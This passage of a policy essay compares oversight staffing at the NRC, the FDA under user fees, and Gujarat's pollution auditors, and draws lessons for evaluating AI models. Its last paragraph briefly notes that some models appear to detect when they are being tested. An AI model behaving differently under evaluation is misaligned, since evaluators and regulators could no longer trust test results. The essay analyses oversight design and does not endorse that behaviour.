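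### Keeping inspectors independent

Inspectors who spend years among the same people may come to trust them too much. The NRC discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with employees or contractors. An inspector can stay at one plant for at most seven years.

The time limit forces residents to leave after they have learned things about a plant that aren't in its documents. In a vote on the 2026 reforms, an NRC commissioner said residents have "the best understanding" of their sites' strengths and weaknesses. Even if all 150 residents stayed for the full seven years, about 21 would have to move each year, and their replacements would need time to learn the plant. Having two residents at a site helps because one can stay while the other is new, whereas a site with only one would lose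 all of its resident's knowledge at each change.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found inconsistent guidance on resident inspectors' tours of duty and objectivity. It also investigated an allegation that a supervisor had suppressed violations at a plant. Whether or not that allegation was true, rotating inspectors between plants wouldn't protect against a supervisor who ignored their reports.

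### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

The cooling water in reactors like the one at Davis-Besse contains boric acid. Water that leaks through small cracks can leave acid on the vessel head, the reactor's steel lid, where it can corrode the steel. By March 2002, the acid had eaten a cavity into the head at Davis-Besse. A hole all the way through would have let cooling water escape from the reactor.

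During a refueling shutdown in 2000, a resident inspector saw the photograph of rust and boric acid on the head. GAO later reproduced it in its report on the case. The NRC therefore had a warning sign two years before the discovery, without having to search for it. Either the inspector didn't realize what the rust could mean, or the information didn't reach someone who would have understood it and insisted on a closer look.

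More resident inspectors would have helped only if one of them had known more about corrosion or had passed the photograph on. A specialist who saw the photograph might have asked the company to clean the head and examine the metal underneath.

The NRC says its lessons-learned task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002 and that senior managers accepted all but two. One group of accepted recommendations concerned how the agency assesses cracking, and another concerned how it learns from problems at other plants, includes those lessons in training, and reviews whether its own programs work. These recommendations mostly change what inspectors know and how the agency uses information.

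The task force also recommended that the NRC measure how fully it staffed its resident offices and set minimum staffing levels (Boger, 2004, *Closeout of Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendation 3.3.5(3)*). A minimum would guard against long vacancies, but it is a much smaller change than bringing the number of inspectors closer to the number of plant employees.

The NRC's leadership may also have failed. In early 2002, the agency decided to let Davis-Besse keep operating for a short time, and its inspector general later reported on that decision, according to the chairman's remarks at a January 2003 NRC briefing. Extra inspectors at the plant could have supplied better evidence, but they would not have made the decision.

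The NRC continued extra inspections at Davis-Besse through 2009 and reviewed 20 assessments of the plant by outside organizations. It paid particular attention to whether employees felt able to raise safety concerns.

### Staffing and reform in 2025 and 2026

The NRC still measures vacancies in its resident offices. Seven offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, down from nine in 2024 (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*). If the measure is an average over the year, an office with two posts would fall below 90% once one post had been empty for about 10 weeks. The agency also missed its 2025 targets for completing standard inspections and for giving residents varied experience, which Aird attributed to the government shutdown.

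The rest of the agency has lost many more people. The agency's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to GAO figures quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which defends the agency's recent record. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that many of those who left were senior experts, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. By spring, new hires outnumbered departures again, and most of the officials and outsiders GAO consulted weren't worried about safety.

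The larger change for plants is a cut in inspection. A 2024 law told the NRC to work more efficiently, and a 2025 executive order told it to reduce unnecessary burdens. King proposed the following changes for a typical site:

| Type of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
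| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem-solving by the plant, performance data and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 | −50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

On March 25, the commissioners approved the plan for everything except security, with some changes (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They kept a smaller version of the team inspection that King had wanted to drop, which adds about 35 hours a year. But they also changed a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years, which removes about 117 hours a year. On these figures, the total would be about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42% rather than the 38% that the NRC still advertises. Engineering inspections alone would fall from 280 hours a year to about 58.

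In a separate decision in April, the commissioners approved changes to security. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), by 2028 plant owners will lead the drills that test their own defenses against attack, while the NRC observes. This brings the NRC a little closer to the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees.

There is a reasonable case for fewer inspections. Over 25 years, the annual number of events that could have led to serious accidents fell by about 60%, while inspection hours fell by only about 7%. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told staff that security, radiation and emergency inspections no longer find much because plants have good practices in place (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*).

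But inspectors may find little because plants know they are coming. When the thrifts around Dallas lost their supervisors, they took more risks. Findings per hour can fall because inspections are working or because they are no longer needed, and the drop alone doesn't show which. King acknowledged that the data couldn't show exactly how many hours a plant needs. The NRC will review the effects, but corrosion and other slow damage might not be visible by then.

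The NRC is keeping its two residents at each plant, but they will have fewer specialists to support them. King expected the changes to reduce regional staffing. Residents would take on some of the specialists' work, including 40 to 80 hours a year of engineering inspection, and serve as a reserve for urgent inspections. The commissioners ordered new training to prepare them. This part of the reform is worrying because the resident at Davis-Besse needed someone with the right knowledge more than extra hours at the plant.

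King also recommended fewer hours for inspecting boric acid corrosion, citing the industry's performance and a survey. Under another change, inspectors will usually document a problem in a public report only if it has actually affected the plant. A problem that might threaten reliability later could count as minor. The owner would still have to fix it, but other inspectors might never read about it. At least one NRC employee formally objected to the new criteria. Rust like that in the Davis-Besse photograph could count as either minor or reportable until someone measured the damage.

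Former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane is more concerned about the agency's independence. The White House can now review its reactor safety rules, and she told CNN that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. She compared the danger to Japan before the Fukushima disaster, when officials let the plant's owner inspect itself. Rules about where resident inspectors live or how long they stay at a plant can't prevent White House pressure on the agency.

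### What AI oversight lacks

Nuclear inspectors have decades of settled knowledge about what can go wrong. Engineers know that boric acid corrodes steel and that fires can disable safety equipment, and they can estimate how often such failures lead to an accident. The NRC can use those estimates to decide that one system needs 20 checks and another needs two. Even with this knowledge, it missed the damage at Davis-Besse. AI evaluators have no comparable accident history, so they would have to guess at many of the probabilities and would be more likely to omit an important check.

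Reactors also change slowly. The average American plant is about 42 years old, and King noted that owners now focus on preserving existing designs rather than modifying them. A resident can spend several years learning one plant, and most of that knowledge stays useful from year to year. An evaluator placed inside an AI company would have to relearn the systems each time the company replaced its models, which could happen many times during a seven-year posting.

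The NRC can also refuse to license a reactor before it operates. In 2026 it approved construction of a new type of small reactor after 14 months of review, which its chairman said was four months ahead of schedule. British and American AI evaluators have often had about a week to test a model, and they can't block its release. Two evaluators inside a company would therefore have much less influence than two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, even with the same access.

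The NRC doesn't assume that two resident inspectors will suit every reactor. King applied that number only to the current fleet of large, water-cooled plants, and left open whether newer designs will need any.

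## Drug reviewers paid from industry fees

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. Before 1992, the FDA had too few reviewers to do this promptly. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to hire more staff, in exchange for a promise to meet deadlines. Approvals became much faster. It is less clear whether the extra staff also examined drugs more carefully, and some evidence suggests that the deadlines made decisions worse.

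### Why reviewers don't repeat the trials

The FDA's medical and scientific reviewers work from data that the manufacturer submits, according to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). The company runs the clinical trials, and the reviewers decide whether the results support the proposed use. They can approve the drug, reject it, or ask the company to resolve particular problems.

The FDA can also comment on a trial before it starts. Under a proposal for 2028 onward, a company could flag a "pivotal protocol", the plan for a trial that it expects to be its main evidence that a drug works. The company would list the questions it needs the FDA to answer first, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Agreeing on the plan in advance makes the company less likely to run a trial that the FDA won't accept. It also saves reviewers from working out later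 whether an unfamiliar method was sound.

A few government reviewers can therefore judge work that took a company's employees years. AI evaluators can't rely on this arrangement as much, because there is no settled protocol for showing that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon.

Drug reviewers still can't find a danger that the trial was too small to reveal. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one case. GAO noted that some drugs had been withdrawn because of side effects too rare to appear in trials. A hundred more reviewers reading the same trial reports wouldn't have found them, so the FDA also has to watch for harm after a drug goes on sale.

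### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). In RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*, Andrew Kish, an official in the FDA's drug center, recalled backlogs of overdue applications and too few staff to handle them.

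The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 introduced user fees, which regulated firms pay to fund the regulator's work. Companies paid a fee for most applications, plus annual fees for their factories and for drugs already on the market. The law listed an application fee of $100,000 for 1993 and $233,000 for 1996, according to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*. By 2016 the application fee was almost $2.4 million, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency doctors.

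In return, the FDA agreed to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The original deadline was 12 months for a standard drug and six months for a "priority" drug, one that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments. In 1997 the standard deadline became 10 months.

A drug doesn't go on sale automatically when the FDA misses a deadline, whereas the proposal for mandatory CAISI testing would let an AI model be released automatically if CAISI missed its deadline. The FDA risks losing fee revenue when it misses deadlines, because Congress has to renew the fee law every five years.

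GAO's figures show how much changed in the first eight years:

| Measure | 1993 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biologics (full-time equivalents) | About 1,300 | About 2,300 |
| Spending on reviews from fees | $9 million | $161 million |
| Spending on reviews from public funds | $127 million | $163 million |
| Share of review spending from fees | 7% | Nearly 50% |
| Median approval time for standard drugs | 27 months | 14 months |

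Fees paid for 78% of the program by 2024, according to RAPS. That year the median time from submission to approval was 11.7 months for all novel drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*.

The improvement was uneven. Between 1998 and 2001, the median approval time for standard drugs with entirely new active ingredients rose from about 13 months to 20, although the FDA was spending more fee money each year. Approval times for biologics (medicines such as vaccines and proteins made from living things) fluctuated with no clear trend.

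### Whether the staff or the fees made reviews faster

Extra federal funding allowed the FDA to expand its review staff rapidly for about five years before the law that introduced industry fees, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). Researchers could therefore ask whether the number of reviewers mattered more than who paid them.

In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and colleagues (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and estimated how review times varied with the number of FDA staff and the characteristics of the company applying. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. Mark Fendrick, one of the senior authors, said, "If you want more rapid assessment of new drugs, hire more people." The amount of funding appeared to matter much more than its source.

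That estimate can't hold for large increases. At 3.3 months per 100 reviewers, the roughly 1,000 reviewers the FDA added between 1993 and 2001 would have cut review times by 33 months. But the median standard review started at only 27 months, and it fell by 13. The first few hundred recruits may have helped most, by clearing the backlog, or the researchers may have counted staff differently from GAO.

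The study also can't fully separate staffing from other changes, because an agency's total staff varies by year rather than by application. Anything else that improved over the same years could make staffing look more effective than it was. Still, the main finding fits with separate work by Olson. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a survey of earlier studies, reports that she linked a heavier workload to longer reviews even after the fees began. Taxpayers could probably have achieved much of the same speed by funding the reviewers directly.

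### Approvals just before a deadline

The fee law also changed the timing of reviewers' decisions. A reviewer with a 12-month deadline has a strong reason to finish in month 12. After that, the review is late whether it takes 13 months or 14, so the reviewer has less reason to hurry.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports this pattern in data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth. The researchers adjusted for staffing, so growth in the number of reviewers doesn't explain the change.

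The claim that decisions close to the deadline are less safe is much more controversial. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having severe problems if the FDA added a "black box" warning, its most serious label warning, or if the drug left the market.

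The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Carpenter admitted that the team had omitted four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records also had errors. He released his data and published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reported in July 2008 that the corrected rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the other 226.

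The main result held after the correction but looked more fragile. These percentages amount to about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 of the 226 others. Before the correction, drugs approved near a deadline were nearly five times as likely as the others to have a severe problem. Afterward they were three times as likely, and four drugs among the 226 could account for most of that change. Throckmorton's objection is hard to reconcile with the study, which put only 28% of approvals near a deadline (88 ÷ 314). The two sides may have defined a deadline approval differently.

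The 2012 paper used a longer period and more measures of safety. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to other drugs | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 times |
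| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 times |
| Discontinuation of a form of the drug | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 times |

The ranges, calculated from the paper's standard errors, are wide because few drugs have serious problems. The data are consistent with anything from a small increase in withdrawals to a very large one.

The difficulty of reviewing some drugs seems unlikely to explain the whole result on its own. A drug with confusing data might take until the deadline to review and also turn out to be less safe, however long the review took. But the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, and many of those were presumably hard to judge too.

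The researchers suspected that reviewers were rushing the final steps of writing the label and consulting outside advisers. FDA staff had complained of too little time for these steps in a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, rejected the 2012 result. They reported clear errors in the data and missing variables that could explain the link. After correcting for both, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had been the FDA economist who answered the 2008 study, so both sides had already taken part in the dispute. Deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs, but it is plausible and still unproven that they also harmed safety.

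### Speed and scrutiny

Reviews can be faster without being less careful, because no one examines an application while it waits in a queue. Suppose 100 reviewers handle 100 applications a year, so each application gets one reviewer-year of work. If the agency hires 77 more reviewers and the number of applications stays the same, each application can get about 1.8 reviewer-years of work and still be finished sooner, because it spends less time waiting.

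Some of the labor added by the FDA's 77% increase in staff went to new duties, so scrutiny of each drug didn't necessarily increase by the same proportion. The 1997 renewal shortened the review deadlines and set time limits for meeting companies and answering their requests during drug development. GAO found that these changes increased reviewers' workload and may have reduced their training and led more of them to leave.

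Withdrawal rates are a rough measure of whether approvals became less safe. The FDA had to withdraw 3.10% of the drugs it approved in the eight years before the fee law and 3.47% of those it approved in the eight years after. Within the second period, the rate rose from 1.56% for drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34% for those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to compare four-year periods. That is a reasonable objection, and the small number of withdrawals also makes the similar eight-year rates only weak evidence that faster review was safe.

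Delay also harms patients who could have benefited from a drug. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* noted how difficult it is to measure the costs and benefits of greater speed. The FDA's deadlines still favored speed inside the agency, because a late decision is obvious immediately, while a bad approval may take years to discover. A government that hired more AI evaluators and judged them by how many tests they finished on time would create the same imbalance. It could partly correct this by having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests and publishing how often the first team had missed something.

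### Whether fees buy influence

User fees may make an agency reluctant to displease the companies that pay them. Wolfe (2014), who founded the health research group at the consumer organization Public Citizen, thought industry funding seemed to affect approvals. He attributed this partly to the money and partly to the changes in law and attitudes that came with each renewal of the fee program.

In a 1998 Public Citizen survey, FDA reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs approved in the previous three years (Lurie 2002, *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate of Drug Withdrawals*). The reviewers could have been wrong about some of those drugs, and disagreements also happen in agencies that aren't funded by fees. But if managers were overruling sound objections, hiring more reviewers would have produced more objections for them to overrule, as the FAA's experts found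 with Boeing.

Several safeguards make it hard for a company to buy a favorable decision:

- Congress sets the basic amount of fee revenue in law. It was about $1.36 billion for fiscal 2025, before adjustments for inflation and workload, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024).
- Companies pay the agency rather than the people who review their drugs. They can't choose a lenient reviewer in the way that a firm might choose its own auditor.
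- The application fee doesn't depend on the decision. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said the money pays for reviewers and timely reviews but "does not buy yes", according to BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind ahead of PDUFA VIII meeting*.
- Application fees supply only 20% of fee revenue, according to the FDA, so offending one applicant costs the agency little.

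The evidence against favoritism is fairly good. Fendrick told HealthDay, in *Drug Company Fees to FDA Don't Buy Special Treatment* (2003), that his team had found no sign of preferential treatment. Large companies do get faster approvals, but Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, say this is mainly because reviewers know companies that have submitted many drugs before and because they favor the first drugs for a disease. However, these findings would not reveal a lower standard that applied to every company equally.

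Companies have more influence over the terms of the program than over any one decision. They negotiate the fees and performance goals with the FDA before each renewal, and Congress treats the resulting bill as one it must pass, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026). FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* describes the fees as payment for services that directly benefit the companies, and rules out discussion of policy in the negotiations. But the choice of which services to fund is important. For the program's first 10 years, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on some kinds of safety monitoring after approval. It then planned to spend $71 million on such monitoring over five years.

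The fees also affected work they didn't pay for. To keep collecting them, the FDA had to maintain its own spending on drug reviews, and the share of its budget for food, medical devices and other programs shrank. FDA officials attributed this partly to the spending requirement and partly to pay raises that Congress hadn't funded. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, but if AI developers paid a fee for testing before release, a government could similarly neglect investigating incidents. A law could prevent this by letting the agency spend the fee on any of its safety work.

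### Staff cuts and the next renewal

The FDA's drug and biologics centers lost thousands of people in 2025 to layoffs, retirements and leadership departures, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026). The newsletter summarizes an Endpoints News analysis of the 53 novel drugs the FDA approved that year. Reviewers met nearly all their deadlines, and only two reviews took more than 12 months.

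This is weak evidence that the FDA could manage with fewer people. Many of the reviews began before the cuts, and a count of approved drugs leaves out applications that stalled. The agency may also have lost fewer reviewers than support staff. Or the remaining reviewers may have met their deadlines by checking less, and any resulting safety problems might not appear for years.

User fees don't fully protect reviewers from budget cuts. The FDA can collect and spend them only if Congress keeps the agency's public funding above a minimum based on its 1997 level and the FDA spends enough public money on drug reviews. These rules stop Congress from replacing public money with fees. But if public funding fell below the minimum, the FDA could also lose the fees, which pay for more than three-quarters of the drug review program. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation*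 (2025) warned that proposed cuts could force the agency to return fees to companies.

The current law expires on September 30, 2027, and the FDA must send Congress its proposal for the next five years by January 15, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Hobbs's *Watchdog Wednesday* (2026) described the draft as cheaper than earlier deals and "lighter on hiring", a first in 30 years.

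The draft would also pay for an outside assessment of the FDA's first reviews of drug applications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this because it thinks the FDA initially turns down too many drugs that it later approves. Some of those refusals may be needless, but others may have made a company fix a real problem, such as a faulty factory. An assessment that also looked for drugs the FDA had approved too readily would be more useful for deciding how many reviewers the agency needs.

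## Pollution inspectors and auditors in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board monitors about 20,000 industrial plants in western India, many of which release more pollution than the law allows. From 2009, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran two overlapping experiments with the board. In one, some plants received extra government inspections, and in the other, some plants could no longer choose or pay their own private auditors. The extra inspections did little to make plants obey the law. The new audit rules made auditors far more honest, and the dirtiest plants then cut their pollution.

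The plants in Gujarat that received more checking were chosen at random. The two groups of plants were alike beforehand, apart from small differences, so any later gap between them probably resulted from the experiment. Researchers who study bank examiners have had to rely on natural experiments such as the move to Dallas.

### Extra inspections at random

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to double the rate of inspection at one group of plants. These plants became only slightly more likely to comply with the pollution limits.

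That result is only weak evidence that doubling a government's AI evaluators would achieve very little, because the board had to make the extra visits at random, whereas inspectors usually chose where to go. When they chose, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. If 10% of plants were extreme polluters, about 90% of random visits would go to the others.

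Duflo and her coauthors suspected that this poor targeting explained the weak effect. To test this, they built a mathematical model of how the board picks its targets and how plants respond, and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. They then simulated different ways of assigning inspections and found that visits the board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

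If each random visit did about as much good as the last, an agency that chose its targets at random would therefore need 300 visits, and three times the staff, to achieve what a selective agency achieves with 100 visits.

The figure comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the finding that random visits did little. It also doesn't show how much the board would have gained from extra inspectors who were free to choose which plants to visit. They might have achieved less than the existing inspectors, because the worst plants were already getting up to ten visits a year, or they might have caught polluters the board had overlooked. The economists found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

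An agency that visits only the plants it suspects can't tell how many violators it is missing elsewhere. To find out, it could reserve a small share of its visits for plants picked at random, then use the results to improve its targeting.

### Penalties for the worst polluters

The board's penalties suggest a second reason why the extra inspections did so little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examined three years of the board's records on the plants in its auditing experiment. When inspectors found a violation, the board could send a letter, issue a legal citation, warn the plant that it would have to close, or order the utility to cut off the plant's power.

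| Pollution reading | Actions the board took | Share that were closure warnings or power cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 times the limit | 305 | Less than 10% |
| 2 to 5 times the limit | 178 | Less than 40% |
| More than 10 times the limit | 126 | More than 70% |

A plant 40% over the limit risked little from an inspection. Doubling the number of visits might have doubled the letters it received without making it worthwhile to clean up. In the checking model, this is a case where the overseer checks more often but the penalty is too small to change the plant's behavior.

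Plants that polluted at more than 10 times the limit had reason to fear being penalized, but the board was probably already inspecting many of them often. The random visits therefore went mostly to plants that had little to fear from an inspection. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it combines evidence from both experiments and the penalty figures cover only the plants in the second.

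The board was a fairly strong regulator compared with the AI testing centers. Among the plants that filed audits during the second experiment, about 10% had had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before it began, and about a quarter had received a citation. There is also a good argument for closing only the worst polluters, since closing every plant slightly over the limit would put many people out of work. But an extra inspector would probably have been more useful if moderate violations had led to moderate fines.

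### Auditors who worked for the plants

Gujarat already had a way to collect information about plants that its inspectors rarely visited. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits, and ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution and send a report to the plant and the state pollution control board.

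The court tried to keep the auditors honest. Each four-person team needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But an auditor could lose a customer by reporting violations and could expect more business if known to be lenient.

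The prices suggest that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, or about $480 at the time. For a typical textile plant, the visits and laboratory tests alone should have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some plants and auditors said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 rupees.

Duflo and colleagues checked the audit reports by sending independent engineers back to plants that had hired their own auditors, to measure the same pollutants in the same places. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors had also reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, while the engineers found readings in that range at only 19%. A reading just under the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention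 than a very low one.

Gujarat's pollution control board knew that the audits were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Industry representatives asked the High Court to abolish the scheme because the board wasn't following up on the reports, but they lost. Hiring more officials to read the audits would have achieved almost nothing, because the reports were inaccurate.

### Changing who hired, paid and checked them

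The auditing experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the other half, the economists and the board changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't replace that auditor with a friendlier one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
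- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants with assigned auditors |
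|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though some auditors were clearly still inventing numbers. Firms that worked for both groups of plants at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when the plant hadn't hired them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

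The economists introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay seems to have helped. The pollution levels that assigned auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. The evidence for the return visits is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited some plants that had hired their own auditors, and audit firms that had recently had a reading checked there became more accurate. The changes probably also depended on each other. Without checks, auditors could have kept a higher fee and skipped the tests, and with random assignment at the old price, they couldn't have paid for the tests.

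The new system needed far fewer people to check the auditors than to do the audits. In 2009, 163 plants with assigned auditors submitted reports. At three visits each, that is 489 visits, and repeating a fifth of them would take about 98 more. Government inspectors didn't make the repeat visits. The researchers did much of the work of assigning auditors, collecting the money and comparing the readings, and a government that made the system permanent would need staff for this.

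### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. They left out plants that had also received extra inspections, to keep the two experiments separate. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants with assigned auditors. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

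Pollution could fall without bringing many plants into compliance because some were so far over the limit. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. The limit was 30, and the standard deviation was 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would lower the average to about 148, still nearly five times the limit.

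Almost all of the reduction was among the dirtiest fifth of readings. Honest reports changed behavior only where the board was likely to act on them, which matches how it penalized plants. A plant at 1.4 times the limit could expect a letter, but a plant at 12 times the limit now had to worry that an honest auditor would report it and the board would penalize it.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The average reduction also depends partly on several extremely dirty plants that had hired their own auditors. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 standard deviations to between 0.11 and 0.14. They believed the readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

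In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of the plants didn't submit an audit, and assigning an auditor made no clear difference to that share. Officially, the board could close a plant for not submitting. Some of these plants had shut down or believed they were exempt, but others chose to risk the penalty. An honest auditor can't help with a plant that never files a report, so the board still needed inspectors.

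The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warned that its effects might fade after two years, for example if the engineers started to collude with the auditors. Still, the experiments show that one regulator could get much better information without hiring many more inspectors.

### How far the results apply to AI

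The inspection experiment suggests that a government should decide what any additional AI evaluators would examine before deciding how many to hire. If a new team repeated routine tests on models that nobody thought dangerous, its work would resemble the random visits in Gujarat. The UK's AISI already tries to avoid this by starting with automated tests and saving its experts for worrying results.

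Deciding what to inspect is probably harder in AI than in Gujarat. The pollution board had years of inspection records, and a plant that polluted heavily one year was likely to pollute the next, but a new AI model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked. There are only about five frontier developers, so evaluators mostly have to choose among models, tests and company decisions rather than among firms. Much of the information they need to choose well belongs to the developers.

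Heavier penalties would also make each evaluator more useful. When fixing a problem would delay a profitable release, a developer in Britain or the United States has about as little reason to fix it as a polluting plant that expects only a letter from the regulator.

For private auditors, the main question is whether the company they audit can replace or underpay them. Evaluators who sign contracts with AI developers have some of the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors. Nobody has shown that these evaluators falsify results, and a testing organization with a public reputation has more to lose than a small audit firm selling cheap reports. But lawmakers writing audit rules for AI should take this conflict of interest seriously, because professional qualifications, limits on repeat work and the threat of losing a certificate didn't prevent it in Gujarat.

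The biggest obstacle to copying the Gujarat system is that many AI hazards have no measurable legal limit. Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and two competent engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar results. There is no agreed limit on how much a model may help someone make a biological weapon, or even an agreed unit for measuring that help.

Without an agreed way to measure results, paying auditors for accuracy could penalize the better auditor. Suppose one team spends two weeks on a model and gets it to reveal a dangerous ability, and a second team then runs standard prompts and finds nothing. Under the Gujarat system, the gap between the two results would count as the first team's error, but in AI that team may simply have been more skillful. Auditors whose pay depended on agreement would have a reason to stick to standard tests and report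 what everyone expected.

The auditors in Gujarat also tested for a fixed list of pollutants, whereas AI evaluators may have to look for hazards that neither the developer nor the government has thought of. Rewarding accurate readings would do little to encourage this kind of search.

Some parts of AI oversight are much closer to measuring pollution. An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether its safeguards block a fixed set of dangerous requests, or whether it reported an incident on time. A second auditor could check the first one's findings. This second check would be easier in one respect than in Gujarat, where the pollution could change between the two visits. A developer can save an exact copy of a model, so a second team could test the same version months later if the company gave it access.

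Advance notice is a problem in both fields. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day, so the engineers' visits were unannounced. An AI developer could also prepare for a scheduled audit, and some models now appear to detect when they are being tested. Surprise visits could catch the company unprepared, but evaluators would still need tests that the model couldn't distinguish from ordinary use.

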